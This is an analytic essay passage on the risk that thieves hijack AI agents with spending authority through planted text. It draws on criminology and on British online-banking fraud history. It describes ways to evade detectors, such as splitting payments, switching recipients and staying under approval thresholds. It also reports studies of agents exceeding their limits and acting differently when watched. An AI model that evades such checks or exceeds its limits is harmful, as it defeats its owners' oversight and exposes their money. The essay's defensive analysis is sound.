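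Better information might instead lead attackers to hit fewer people. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that self-spreading ransomware has generally locked whatever it reached, with at most a few simple rules for what to skip. Some Russian groups, for example, spare computers with a Russian keyboard installed. Attackers with capable AI could decide case by case whether a victim is worth attacking. A thief who wants to stay unnoticed might pass over a thousand agents with $50 limits and use only the one that can spend $50,000. The bakery would then be safer than the formula implies, and the firm with the $50,000 agent would be in more danger.

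### What holds attackers back

The most direct defence is to limit what an agent can spend. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest in which people tried to talk a payment agent into sending money to recipients that its rules didn't allow. An authorization layer outside the language model controlled the payments, and a limit of this kind holds even when an attacker has fooled the model. Participants made 4,371 usable attempts across all levels, and nobody won the top prize of $5,000.

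However, such a layer can enforce only the rules it is given. A false invoice that fits the rules will go through. Users also have a reason to loosen the rules, since an agent that can spend only $50 isn't much help to a bakery. A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total, either. Srivastava and Paul's detectors flagged 90% of cases in which an agent went over its limit, but only 53% of those in which it split a large payment into smaller ones, and none of those in which it kept switching between recipients. These figures are rough, because each is based on about 30 cases.

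Reversible payments reduce m, but only if someone notices the theft in time. Users lose this protection when they connect an agent to a payment system that cannot reverse transfers.

Shared models also help defenders. A developer can update the model behind a million agents overnight, whereas getting a million people to choose better passwords is nearly hopeless. If the update lowers p from 1% to 0.1%, it does so for every user, including those who have never heard of prompt injection.

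Attackers can then rehearse against the updated model. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." A fix may end one campaign without making the next one much more expensive. In the example, a profitable campaign under a $500 limit brings in $1,000, enough to fund six campaigns at $150 each, so one success can pay for several failures.

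Mass attacks are also easy to notice. Planted text has to be where agents can read it, so defenders can look for it there. Google has searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for planted instructions, but many of the passages it found were harmless, such as examples in research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. False evidence would be even harder to find this way.

Attackers who expect to be noticed may move to methods that defenders can't see. In a model by Nagaraj and Lee, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a visible method and a hidden one, with diminishing returns to each. If the two are equally rewarding at first, each gets half the effort. With one plausible setting for how fast the returns diminish, a detector that halves the reward from the visible method raises the hidden method's share to 80%. The model's weak point is its assumption that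 total effort is fixed. An attacker whose best method is no longer profitable can also find other work, and then detection reduces attacks overall.

Finally, attackers compete with each other. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to fishing in waters open to anyone. Money that one phisher steals is no longer there for the rest. Newcomers keep arriving until the average phisher earns no more than they could in another job. By then there are so many phishers that together they steal less than a smaller group would.

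As a made-up example, suppose that phishers who put in E thousand hours a month can keep stealing 10E − E² thousand dollars a month. If they could earn $4 an hour elsewhere, new phishers stop joining when total effort reaches 6,000 hours, because the $24,000 stolen then averages $4 an hour. If automation halves the cost of an hour's work to $2, effort rises to 8,000 hours, but the total stolen falls to $16,000. Herley and Florêncio concluded that growing numbers of phishing emails were a sign of falling revenue.

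If this carried over to agents, cheaper attacks would mean more attempts and smaller losses. But delegation also puts more money within attackers' reach. If it doubled the amount they could steal at each level of effort, while work still cost $4 an hour, the total stolen would rise from $24,000 to $32,000. If the cost also halved, the total would be $18,000. So losses could rise or fall, depending on whether the money agents control grows faster than attacks get cheaper.

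Competition also takes time to reduce profits. Herley and Florêncio mention the English privateers who plundered Spanish and French ships from 1625 to 1630. Danger and poor information kept rivals away at first, and it took about four years for competition to remove the unusually high profits. The first attackers who work out how to steal from agents might earn unusually high profits for a similar period.

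### How autonomy differs from authority

Authority affects s and L directly, because it determines which agents have anything to offer a thief and how much each can lose. Autonomy mainly affects p, since it removes the person who might stop the agent after an attack has fooled it. One can write this as

p = q · (1 − r·k)

where q is the share of agents that the attack fools, r is the share of their actions that a person reviews, and k is the chance that the reviewer stops a bad one. More autonomy means a lower r. The worked example had no review, so p was the same as q.

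Suppose instead that people review every payment and stop nine out of ten fraudulent ones. The text still fools 1% of the agents, but only 0.1% of all agents complete the payment, so the attacker receives one payment instead of ten. With a $500 limit, the attacker now loses $50 instead of making $850. The limit at which the attacker breaks even rises from $75 to $750.

The attack loses money at a $50 limit whether or not anyone reviews the payments, but earns $850 at a $5,000 limit even with review. Review matters most between these limits, where an attack would be profitable without review but one success doesn't cover the cost of all the failed attempts.

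Many users will review only large payments, as the bakery owner does when she lets her agent pay anything under $500 without asking. A thief has good reason to stay below that threshold, so L becomes roughly the most the agent can spend without approval. For this thief, raising the approval threshold has the same effect as raising a spending limit.

Autonomy can also increase L by letting a theft repeat. If the bakery's agent pays a false invoice for $480 every week and the owner checks her statements once a month, she loses $1,920 before she finds out. The delay also raises m, because by then it may be too late to recall the earliest payments.

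k depends on how carefully people review the agent's actions. Dykstra warns that attackers can exploit approval fatigue where agents produce many small changes, or frame an action as urgent so that someone approves it without careful review. If the reviewers in the example stopped only half of the bad payments instead of nine in ten, the attack with a $500 limit would make $350, even though every payment nominally required human approval.

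Human review of a very small payment costs more than it could save. Srivastava and Paul calculate that one review costs about a dollar, 143 times the median payment of $0.007 in their records. Users who let agents make such payments therefore have to rely on limits and automatic checks.

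## Criminology: how offenders choose targets

Crime in the United States rose steeply in the 1960s and early 1970s, although most Americans were getting richer and better educated. This puzzled criminologists who blamed crime on poverty. In 1979 the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson offered an explanation called routine activity theory. It holds that a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there to stop it. More targets or fewer guardians can therefore increase crime even if the number of likely offenders stays the same.

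Cohen and Felson found both changes in ordinary life after the war. More women took paid jobs and more people lived alone, so more homes stood empty during the day. Household goods also became easier to carry. The lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. Clarke (1999) writes in *Hot Products* that light electronic goods helped drive up burglary in the 1970s because most homes now contained something a thief could easily sell.

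Many other things changed in those decades, so the trends alone can't show that empty homes and light televisions caused the burglaries. Cohen and Felson also compared thefts of different goods with the amounts shipped each year. By that rough measure, the risk of theft was about 220 times as high for motor vehicles as for furniture and similar goods. Poverty might explain why someone steals, but not why the risk differs so much between goods.

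People who link a card to an agent put money somewhere new, and often they stop watching it. This gives existing thieves a new target but doesn't create new thieves.

### What makes a target attractive

Cohen and Felson described a suitable target by four properties, abbreviated VIVA: value, inertia, visibility and accessibility. Inertia is whatever makes a target hard to carry off or overpower, such as the weight of a refrigerator.

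They described the list in only one paragraph, and meant it to cover victims of assault as well as stolen goods. Clarke thought it left out what thieves do with things after stealing them. His own list, for theft alone, is CRAVED: concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable. Burglars take video recorders and leave food processors, which are just as easy to carry but less enjoyable to own. Robbers in the American West stopped targeting silver shipments from California once the mines cast the metal in 600-pound lumps.

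Clarke suspects that the last item, ease of disposal, largely determines how much thieves steal. When police in one study posed as buyers of stolen cars, car theft in the neighbourhood went up. This fits the economic argument that the difficulty of cashing out limits cybercrime, and it suggests that a new way to cash out could attract thieves even if agents became no easier to fool.

*Understanding Shoplifting of Fast-Moving Consumer Goods* tests CRAVED on 7,468 products in 204 American supermarkets. Shoplifters took more of the products that were concealable, valuable, enjoyable and disposable, as Clarke would predict. But they also took more of the less available products, possibly because shops restrict access to whatever thieves like best. Clarke had warned about this problem, noting that many American supermarkets sold cigarettes only from a separate booth.

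Newman and Clarke later extended the list to online commerce, where they argue that information is a main ingredient of every product. Nobody seems to have scored AI agents this way. As a simple example, the table compares the bakery owner's agent when it could only summarise her email with the same agent when it could pay invoices under $500 by itself.

| | Agent that only summarises email | Agent that pays invoices under $500 | Basis for the entry |
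|---|---|---|---|
| Value | No money; some private information | Up to $500 per payment, possibly many times | The money follows from the settings; the worth of the information is judgement |
| Inertia | High, because the agent can't send anything out | Low, because the agent moves the money itself | Judgement, since a bank may still reverse the payment |
| Visibility | Low | Low, though a supplier might notice invoices paid within seconds at 3 a.m. | Judgement |
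| Accessibility | High, because anyone can email it | High, for the same reason | Follows from the design |

Letting the agent make payments greatly changed its value and inertia as a target, but not its accessibility. The owner might well feel that her security was unchanged, since the agent reads the same inbox as before.

Visibility is the hardest entry to interpret. A burglar has to see a house to choose it, but someone who plants text for any agent that reads it doesn't have to know that the bakery exists. The paying agent is also vulnerable on one of Clarke's additions, how easily a theft can be concealed. He points out that stealing a pound coin is much safer if the purse is full, and a false flour invoice is likewise hard to spot among forty real ones.

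There is evidence against relying much on such scores online. Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, studied who fell victim to six kinds of cybercrime in a sample of 9,161 people. Visibility clearly mattered, the results for accessibility were mixed, and value had almost no effect. If the same were true of AI agents, giving an agent more money would hardly change its chance of being attacked.

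That result is roughly what one would expect from mass attacks, which reach rich and poor alike. It also concerns who becomes a victim, not how much they lose. The survey predates AI agents, so it can't show whether thieves will use a hijacked agent's access to pick out richer victims.

### The guardian who stopped looking

Guardians can be ordinary people as well as police officers. Neighbours working in their gardens protect the houses next door without intending to, and much of that protection disappeared when neighbours took jobs in town.

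The bakery owner was this kind of guardian when she approved every payment. She looked at the invoices because she had to pay them, and she would probably have noticed one from a flour mill she had never heard of. Once she let the agent pay small bills, no person checked them.

The agent then took over her job of reading invoices, so it is now the account's guardian, but an attacker could also use it to empty the account.

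Criminologists have since shown that guardianship depends more on a guardian's capability than on their presence, and *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) draws on this work. The owner who approves forty drafts without opening them is present but not capable. In the economic model, r measures how often a guardian is present and k measures how capable the guardian is.

Later versions of the theory also include place managers, who look after a setting, and handlers, who have some influence over the offender, as a parent does. The bank and the email provider are place managers for the bakery, and they remain in that role after the owner stops looking.

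Software can do some of this work. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, count spam filters, antivirus programs and automatic moderators as guardians. But in Leukfeldt and Yar's survey, technical guardianship had almost no effect on who became a victim. People may install more protection because they take more risks or have already had trouble, which would hide some of its benefit. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a filter can replace an owner who checks the invoice.

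### How offenders weigh a crime

Routine activity theory takes the supply of offenders as given. The rational-choice view, which Clarke and Derek Cornish developed in the 1980s, assumes that offenders weigh the effort, risk and reward of a particular crime, using whatever information they have. This is close to the profit condition, but the reward needn't be money. For example, joyriders prefer sporty cars, while thieves who steal to resell prefer expensive ones.

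Cybercriminals often behave as this view predicts. Ife and colleagues cite research showing that criminals charge more for access to infected computers in Western countries, and that people who get into stolen email accounts search them for words like "bank" and "money". Other offences fit the view less well; for example, someone who stumbles on a bug in a website may exploit it out of curiosity.

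*Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on motives and found that offenders were driven by revenge, curiosity, recognition and the challenge of beating a security system, as well as money. It also found low self-control among offenders, which is hard to reconcile with careful calculation. The evidence is thin because skilled criminals rarely answer surveys. For one survey, researchers contacted 59,009 account holders at services that knock websites offline for a fee, and got partial answers from 821. When respondents rated their skill from 1 to 10, the most common answer was 10 and the second most common was 1.

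If offenders respond to their circumstances, defenders can reduce crime by changing those circumstances, without knowing who the offenders are. Clarke called this situational crime prevention. Its five methods are to increase the effort a crime takes, increase its risk, reduce its rewards, remove provocations and remove excuses. For the bakery, requiring the owner's approval for any new supplier would add effort, checking the identity of whoever receives the money would add risk, and limiting spending would reduce the reward. Removing provocations and excuses is more useful against pub fights and online abuse than against a stranger who wants $480.

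### Does blocked crime go elsewhere?

The usual objection to protecting a target is that offenders will just move to another. Criminologists call this displacement, and it can also mean a change of place, time, method or type of crime. But protecting one target can also reduce crime against others nearby, which is called diffusion of benefits.

The best-known review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. These evaluations included 574 checks for displacement or diffusion, of which 26% showed signs of displacement and 27% showed signs of diffusion. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, displacement between places tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime. For example, a scheme that prevents 100 burglaries but leads to 50 extra ones in the next district still prevents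 50 overall.

Results differ by type. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, gives these rates:

| What offenders changed | Times checked | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Guerette cites an older review, from 1993, in which 91% of 33 studies likewise found little or no displacement. New identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, with no sign of an increase in the other crimes that researchers considered likely substitutes.

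These percentages measure how often researchers saw signs of displacement, so the 26% figure is not the share of crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* warns that many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident answer and that a few gave no data at all. Guerette adds that some displacement is undetectable because offenders may move to crimes that police rarely hear about, such as internet fraud.

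When a target becomes harder to rob, a thief may give up instead of moving to another. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a summary by the European Crime Prevention Network, suggests that many offenders only chose the target because it was easy. Moving also means accepting more effort, more risk or less money, since the thief would already have been attacking the next target if it were better, and some thieves will decide that the next crime isn't worth committing.

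Diffusion could work in an unusual way for agents. In the worked example from the economic model, a planted text costs the thief $150 and earns $1,000 when agents have a $500 limit. If nine in ten of the vulnerable agents get a check that stops the theft, the text earns only $100 and the thief loses $50. The remaining tenth are then safer too, although their owners did nothing, at least until many more agents read the text and make the theft profitable again.

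Displacement is probably more common online than in these studies, though. Guerette writes that offenders are more likely to move when they want money, know other methods and have other targets close by. All three conditions often hold for online thieves. Nearly half of the checks in the review concerned movement between places, which Ife and colleagues say is effectively "free" for cybercriminals. A spammer whose server gets blocked can change its address. After police closed the drug market Silk Road in 2013, a successor appeared in less than a month.

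Bank fraud also moved in some cases after banks improved their controls. For agents, 26% is therefore probably too low a guess for displacement, but there is little evidence that all blocked attacks will reappear elsewhere. Attackers can easily switch to a new server, but they may find it harder to set up a new way to cash out.

### Is the theory empty, and does it work online?

Steinmetz (2025), in *Routine Activities Theory?*, argues that the theory's necessary elements are potentially tautological. If a thief robs the bakery's account, the theory's defenders can say that the account must have been a suitable target and that its guardian wasn't capable, and if nobody robs it, they can say the reverse. He adds that if suitability is only what the offender perceives, the theory is indistinguishable from rational choice or deterrence theory. He also finds it vague about which changes in daily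 life should matter.

The complaint is fair when people apply the theory after a crime, but weaker when they score the targets beforehand, because the scores can then turn out to be wrong. In the supermarkets, availability had the opposite effect to the one predicted, and value predicted almost nothing in Leukfeldt and Yar's survey. A defender of the theory could blame the measurements in both cases, which is perhaps why Steinmetz prefers to treat the theory as an "approach" that helps researchers describe crime. The VIVA table for the bakery similarly helps describe what changed when the agent gained access to money, but it can't predict how many more attacks will follow.

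Another objection is that the theory needs an offender and a target to meet at a particular place and time, which seems to mean little on the internet. Every website is about equally far from every other, and someone may open a scam email days after it was sent.

Ife and colleagues reply that distance and time still matter online. A page that many others link to is easier to reach than one that takes ten clicks to find. People have favourite sites, and criminals learn to find them there. Networks of infected computers are busier by day, when people have their machines on. Ife and colleagues propose treating a website, service or piece of software as a "cyberplace", so that defenders can look for those that attract unusual amounts of crime.

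An agent encounters an attacker when it reads the attacker's text, which can happen in the inboxes, feeds and pages it regularly reads. A page that thousands of agents visit resembles what criminologists call a crime generator, a place such as a shopping mall where the crowd creates opportunities for crime. Agents also change when these encounters can happen, because an agent that works all night keeps reading text from strangers while its owner is asleep.

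Recent research has mostly applied criminology to agents as offenders. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) argues that criminologists should treat AI agents as part of society in their own right. Lemieux and Abouzeid examine 18 incidents in which agents broke rules or exceeded their limits, and ask which guardians and place managers could have contained them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tests whether agents take fewer shortcuts after reading a note that a human auditor reviews every file change.

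*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that tested a similar warning. Telling agents that a human auditor reviewed their chat doubled the number of posts about their own tasks, although the theory predicted fewer. Many of the posts reported a faulty test, so the agents may have treated the auditor as someone to report problems to. The agents also cheated slightly less, but that comparison was exploratory.

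Such experiments show how an agent behaves when it thinks someone is watching, but not whether a thief prefers agents that nobody watches. The theory remains largely untested for agents as targets. Researchers could test it directly by scoring agents in advance on their spending limits, what they read and how often a person reviews their actions, then recording which ones attackers hijack and how much they take. The companies that run agents probably hold most of the records needed.

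## Historical evidence: what criminals did when banking went online

Before the late 1990s, people usually moved money out of a British bank account by visiting a branch, writing a cheque or phoning the bank. Online banking let anyone with the right password do it from anywhere. Customers had given a remote channel authority over their money, much as the bakery owner did when she connected her agent to her account. Criminals have had more than twenty years to respond to that change.

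This makes online banking a natural experiment, though an imperfect one, because banks, customers and thieves all changed their behaviour at the same time and no similar country stayed offline for comparison. But the British record is unusually good. The payments industry's figures for online-banking losses go back to 2004, first from the trade body APACS and now from UK Finance, which represents the banks.

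### From stolen passwords to persuaded customers

The first online-banking thieves collected passwords with phishing emails and fake bank websites. U.K. online-banking fraud losses nearly doubled from £12 million in 2004 to £23 million in 2005, and iTnews' *Web banking fraud losses double in U.K* attributes the rise to more numerous and more sophisticated phishing attacks.

Some of these thieves may have previously committed card fraud in shops. Britain was introducing Chip and PIN, which made shoppers enter a code instead of signing. According to Finextra's *UK online banking crime rises as card and cheque fraud falls*, card fraud losses at UK shops fell by £146.7 million in two years, but total card fraud fell by only about £80 million. Other card fraud therefore grew by about £67 million, and online-banking fraud grew by another £21 million. Even if thieves leaving the shops caused all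 of that growth, it offset only about 60% of the fall in shop losses.

Banking malware takes passwords directly from the victim's computer. The best-known program, Zeus, recorded what people typed and collected logins for many banks. In October 2010 the FBI arrested members of a ring it accused of using Zeus. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues) reports the FBI's claim that the ring tried to steal $220 million and got $70 million.

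Some thieves targeted the employees with the most authority over money. They sent tailored emails to small and medium-sized firms, aiming to infect the computers of the finance chief or the payroll department. By September 2011 the FBI was investigating about 400 such cases, with losses of $85 million, an average of over $200,000 per case.

Banks responded by asking for more than a password. A one-time code works for a single login or payment, so a thief who records one can't reuse it. HSBC gave its online customers a security keypad in 2011, and Royal Bank of Scotland and NatWest used card readers, according to Scams Awareness' *UK:Online banking fraud up 71pc despite rise of log-in gadgets* (2014). Banks also checked in the background for suspicious transactions. Losses from online banking fraud fell from £59.7 million in 2009 to £35.4 million in 2011, and more than half of that drop came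 before HSBC introduced its keypad. By 2014, losses had risen again to £60.4 million.

By then many thieves were asking customers for what they needed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Online Banking Fraud Jumps 50% in 2014* describes callers who pretended to be from the victim's bank or the police and got people to reveal their card details and PIN, or to move their money into a "safe account" that the caller controlled. In 2016 the industry stopped 64p of every £1 of attempted fraud, down from 70p a year earlier. According to Professional Security, the industry's explanation was that criminals had turned to deceiving customers because banks were catching malware attacks on their systems.

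One-time codes protect against a thief who copies a code, but a thief can still phone the customer and ask for one. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) still lists this as a common way to misuse cards. Criminals persuade customers to share a code, then use it for a purchase or to add the victim's card to their own digital wallet. UK Finance credits the codes with reducing the average loss in remote fraud using stolen card details, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but the number of cases more than doubled.

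In authorised push payment fraud, the customer logs in, passes the bank's checks and sends the money to the criminal, who doesn't need the customer's password or code. Sometimes the customer means to pay someone honest, such as a solicitor, but the criminal supplies different account details. These redirection scams caused over half of authorised losses in 2020 but less than a quarter in 2025. Banks can now warn customers when the name on an account doesn't match the name they entered, which may explain part of the fall.

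Such a check doesn't help when the victim knows the payee's name and trusts it. Losses to dishonest sellers, fake investments, false romances and advance-fee scams rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million. Some of these cases began years earlier, because victims of investment and romance scams can take a long time to realise they have been deceived.

### Losses compared with use

The table shows British losses in millions of pounds. Card-not-present fraud means using stolen card details online, by phone or by mail order. The banking figures up to 2012 come from McGuire and Dowling (2013), in *Cyber crime*, a review for the Home Office. Those for 2013 and 2014 come from The Global Treasurer's *UK Online Banking Fraud Losses Increase* (2015). The early card figures come from iTnews, Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* and Finextra's *Fraud losses on UK cards on the up*. The first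 figure for authorised fraud comes from Mortgage Solutions (2018), and the rest come from UK Finance. A dash means that these sources give no figure.

| Year | Online or remote banking | Card-not-present | Authorised push payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 12.2 | 151 | – |
| 2005 | 23.2 | 183 | – |
| 2006 | 33.5 | – | – |
| 2007 | 22.6 | – | – |
| 2008 | 52.5 | 328.4 | – |
| 2009 | 59.7 | – | – |
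| 2010 | 46.7 | – | – |
| 2011 | 35.4 | about 221 | – |
| 2012 | 39.6 | 245.8 | – |
| 2013 | 40.9 | 301.1 | – |
| 2014 | 60.4 | – | – |
| 2015 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 137.0 | 432.3 | – |
| 2017 | 156.1 | 408.4 | 236 |
| 2018 | 152.9 | 506.4 | – |
| 2019 | 150.7 | 470.2 | – |
| 2020 | 197.3 | 452.6 | 420.7 |
| 2021 | 199.5 | 412.5 | 583.2 |
| 2022 | 163.1 | 395.7 | 485.2 |
| 2023 | 151.7 | 360.5 | 459.7 |
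| 2024 | 143.5 | 412.5 | 484.0 |
| 2025 | 104.4 | 423.5 | 576.4 |

The first column covers only online banking until 2014, but adds telephone and mobile banking from 2016. UK Finance warns that its figures for authorised fraud are comparable only from 2020.

Total fraud losses can rise even as the loss on each pound spent falls. Silicon UK reports that card-not-present fraud rose 243% between 2001 and 2008, while card-not-present spending rose 524%, so the loss per pound fell by about 45%. Fraud across all types of card payment peaked in February 2002 at 18.9p per £100 spent, according to Action Fraud. UK Finance puts it at 8.4p in 2016 and 5.7p in 2025.

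The risk to each online-banking customer was also small. Hugo-Webb (2015), in *UK Online Banking Fraud Losses Grows by 48%*, counts 53,192 incidents in 2014 among about 30 million customers, or roughly one for every 560 customers. That year's losses averaged about £2 per customer.

Losses from mobile banking fraud also grew at first, from £5.7 million in 2016 to £49 million in 2024, and fell for the first time in 2025. UK Finance says the number of cases has grown with the use of mobile banking.

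Authorised fraud is harder to judge, because UK Finance doesn't report it as a share of the total value of bank transfers. Between 2020 and 2025 the number of cases rose 60% and losses rose 37%. Open banking offers a partial comparison. It lets apps start payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's permission, which resembles delegation to an agent more closely than ordinary online banking does. Open Banking (2026) reports anecdotal feedback from banks that fraud there is growing broadly in line with payments.

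Counting attacks can be even more misleading than counting losses. McGuire and Dowling cite industry reports of 51,161 phishing websites aimed at UK banks in 2009 and 256,641 in 2012. Over the same period, online-banking losses fell by a third. Too many phishers competing for the same money could explain this, but so could better bank controls, and some of the increase in reported sites may reflect better reporting.

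### Why mules were scarcer than passwords

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, use a US rule called Regulation E to explain why stolen passwords are hard to cash out. The rule caps a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer at $50, and most banks refund even that.

Florêncio and Herley conclude that if a bank promises to refund transfers that need only a password, it must be able to reverse them. Otherwise, any customer could send her savings to an untraceable account of her own, report a theft and collect a refund, and banks can't afford to pay such claims. For payments that it couldn't reverse, such as a cashier's cheque, the bank wanted the customer to come in, show identification and sign.

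Thieves therefore recruited money mules. Many mules thought they had real jobs working from home as payments clerks for foreign firms. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires the other $8,100 to the thief. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule.

| | Before the bank notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
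|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has in effect robbed the mule, who sent the second payment in person and can't deny it. If the mule has no money left, a bank bears the loss.

The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled a single transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to the gang. Passwords were far easier to get. Researchers who watched one network of infected computers, Torpig, found 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, using them all would have taken about 300,000 mules a year. The network equipment company Cisco estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule.

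The low prices of stolen logins were further evidence of this. Sellers asked for at most about 5% of an account's balance, which would leave roughly 95% or more for whoever could empty it. These are asking prices, though, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published report of anyone seeing a sale go through.

Five thefts from American organisations that Krebs documented also provide some direct evidence on reversals. Criminals moved about $5 million, and banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of it. The thieves and their mules therefore kept about 20%, the same share as in the worked example for hijacked agents. Five cases that came to a journalist's attention may not be typical.

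A thief could try to escape notice by taking small amounts. Florêncio and Herley consider a thief who wants to steal $10,000 in a thousand payments of $10 and has to stop once anyone notices. To have an even chance of finishing, the thief must keep the risk of discovery below 0.07% per payment.

If money mules limit how much thieves can take, making passwords harder to steal may not reduce losses. Thieves already have many more passwords than they can use, so they could lose most of them and still keep every mule busy. Losses would fall if thieves recruited fewer mules or if banks froze the mules' accounts sooner.

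This reasoning fits consumers better than businesses. In *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), Krebs objects that the main victims of stolen bank logins were small and medium-sized businesses. Florêncio and Herley accept that Regulation E doesn't protect businesses and that thieves often target them, but think there are too few businesses to support the huge losses others claimed. If thieves took $10,000 a year from each of 1% of the 1.25 million American businesses with 10 to 1,000 employees, they would make $125 million a year. Even so, a business whose login is stolen could lose everything in its account.

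### Faster payments and cryptocurrency

British banks began introducing Faster Payments at the end of May 2008. Transfers that used to take days now arrive almost at once, so a thief can move money on before anyone tries to recall it. But MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS* reports that online-banking losses were much the same in the second half of 2008 as in the first. Losses rose 14% in 2009 and then fell for two years.

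Fast transfers seem to matter more when the victim sends the money. In 2025, victims of authorised fraud lost £576 million, of which they sent £461 million, or 80%, through Faster Payments. But Faster Payments is also the usual way to send money between British accounts, so this doesn't prove that speed makes a transfer riskier.

These victims also do part of a mule's job, because they send the money themselves and can't claim that a thief did it. The scammer still needs an account to receive the payment, and often uses a mule's. The industry disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025, according to UK Finance's intelligence unit.

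Cryptocurrency weakens the cash-out limit further, because no bank can recall a payment once the network has confirmed it. A criminal who gets a ransomware victim to pay in cryptocurrency doesn't need a mule. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* lists ransomware and other offences related to cryptocurrencies among the new crimes that had appeared since 2012. A thief who starts with money in a bank account still has to exchange it for cryptocurrency, which gives the bank or the exchange a chance to stop the transfer. UK Finance reports the types of bank payment victims made, but not how much of the money later became cryptocurrency.

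### Who pays for fraud

Liability rules influenced which payments banks protected first. Chip and PIN, which was meant mainly to prevent fraud with physical cards, cost £1–2 billion. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, suggests that banks paid for it because they bore most of the losses from that fraud. Card-not-present fraud was larger, but its cost was spread over many merchants, and comparatively little was spent on preventing it.

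When banks added a password step to online purchases, some also changed their terms. Royal Bank of Scotland told customers they were "financially responsible for all uses of RBS Secure", its version of the system. Card-not-present losses then fell from £328.4 million in 2008 to £245.8 million in 2012.

However, the industry's figures at the time covered only the losses of banks and merchants, so they left out any fraud that a bank blamed on the customer and refused to refund. Anderson and colleagues also suspected that part of the fall came from shifting liability to merchants and cardholders. Nobody knows how large that part was, so the fall is weak evidence that the password step worked.

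Customers who had authorised a payment themselves had less protection. The consumer group Which? formally complained about this in 2016, and in October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator made reimbursement mandatory. The duty covers individuals, charities and very small businesses that send money between UK accounts through Faster Payments. A parallel rule covers CHAPS, a system for large transfers. The duty applies to payments of up to £85,000, and victims have 13 months to claim.

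In the first year, firms repaid 88% of the losses the duty covered, or £173 million according to Computer Weekly. Across all authorised fraud, including payments the duty doesn't cover, the share of losses returned to victims rose from 56% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. For purchase scams, it rose from 62% to 78%.

The fraud continued to grow, with losses up 19% in 2025, and UK Finance writes that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud." UK Finance represents the firms that have to pay, and it wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost. One year is also too short to judge the rule, especially when some of the scams began before it took effect. But a refund takes nothing back from the thief, so the duty to reimburse can reduce the thief's profit only if it leads banks to block more payments or freeze more mules' accounts.

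Thieves might also switch to payments that the duty doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers rose 40% in 2025, twice as fast as losses on Faster Payments. But losses on international transfers had already nearly doubled in 2024, when the duty was in force for only the last three months, so the duty can't explain most of the increase.

### The long view of costs

Anderson and colleagues estimated in 2012 what each kind of crime cost a typical citizen in a year. Tax and welfare fraud cost a few hundred pounds, payment fraud a few pounds, and new computer crimes tens of pence. People's efforts to avoid the new computer crimes cost much more than the criminals earned from them.

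Anderson and colleagues estimated that fear of online banking fraud cost the UK about £450 million, nearly ten times the £46.7 million in direct losses in 2010. They based this on surveys suggesting that security fears kept 16% of people in the UK from banking online, and on a saving of about $70 a year in support costs for each new online customer. They call the estimate highly uncertain, partly because some of these people may have had other reasons to avoid online banking.

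Security measures can also drive customers away. The British Retail Consortium, in a survey cited by McGuire and Dowling, estimated that in 2011–12 online retailers lost £77.3 million directly to crime and £111.6 million in sales because security checks put customers off.

Anderson, Barton and colleagues repeated the exercise seven years later in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). They found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, and that about half of all property crime was now online. Business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate an executive or supplier to get a payment, had become significant enough to mention. As in the first study, they recommended spending less on products such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals.

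### How far the comparison with agents goes

Theft from agents will probably take years to peak, as theft from online banking did. Online-banking losses grew fivefold between 2004 and 2009, years after banks introduced the service, and mobile-banking losses grew for eight years. Low theft from agents in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that theft will be low in 2031. The delay may be shorter for agents, because they have spread faster than online banking did and thieves already have money mules and scripts.

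The cash-out limit should still apply where agents pay by methods that a bank can reverse. But agents could make mules less scarce. An agent that can receive and send money could pass on stolen funds without its owner knowing, and a thief might hijack many such agents at once. Whether this worked would depend on how quickly banks froze the accounts, as they do with human mules.

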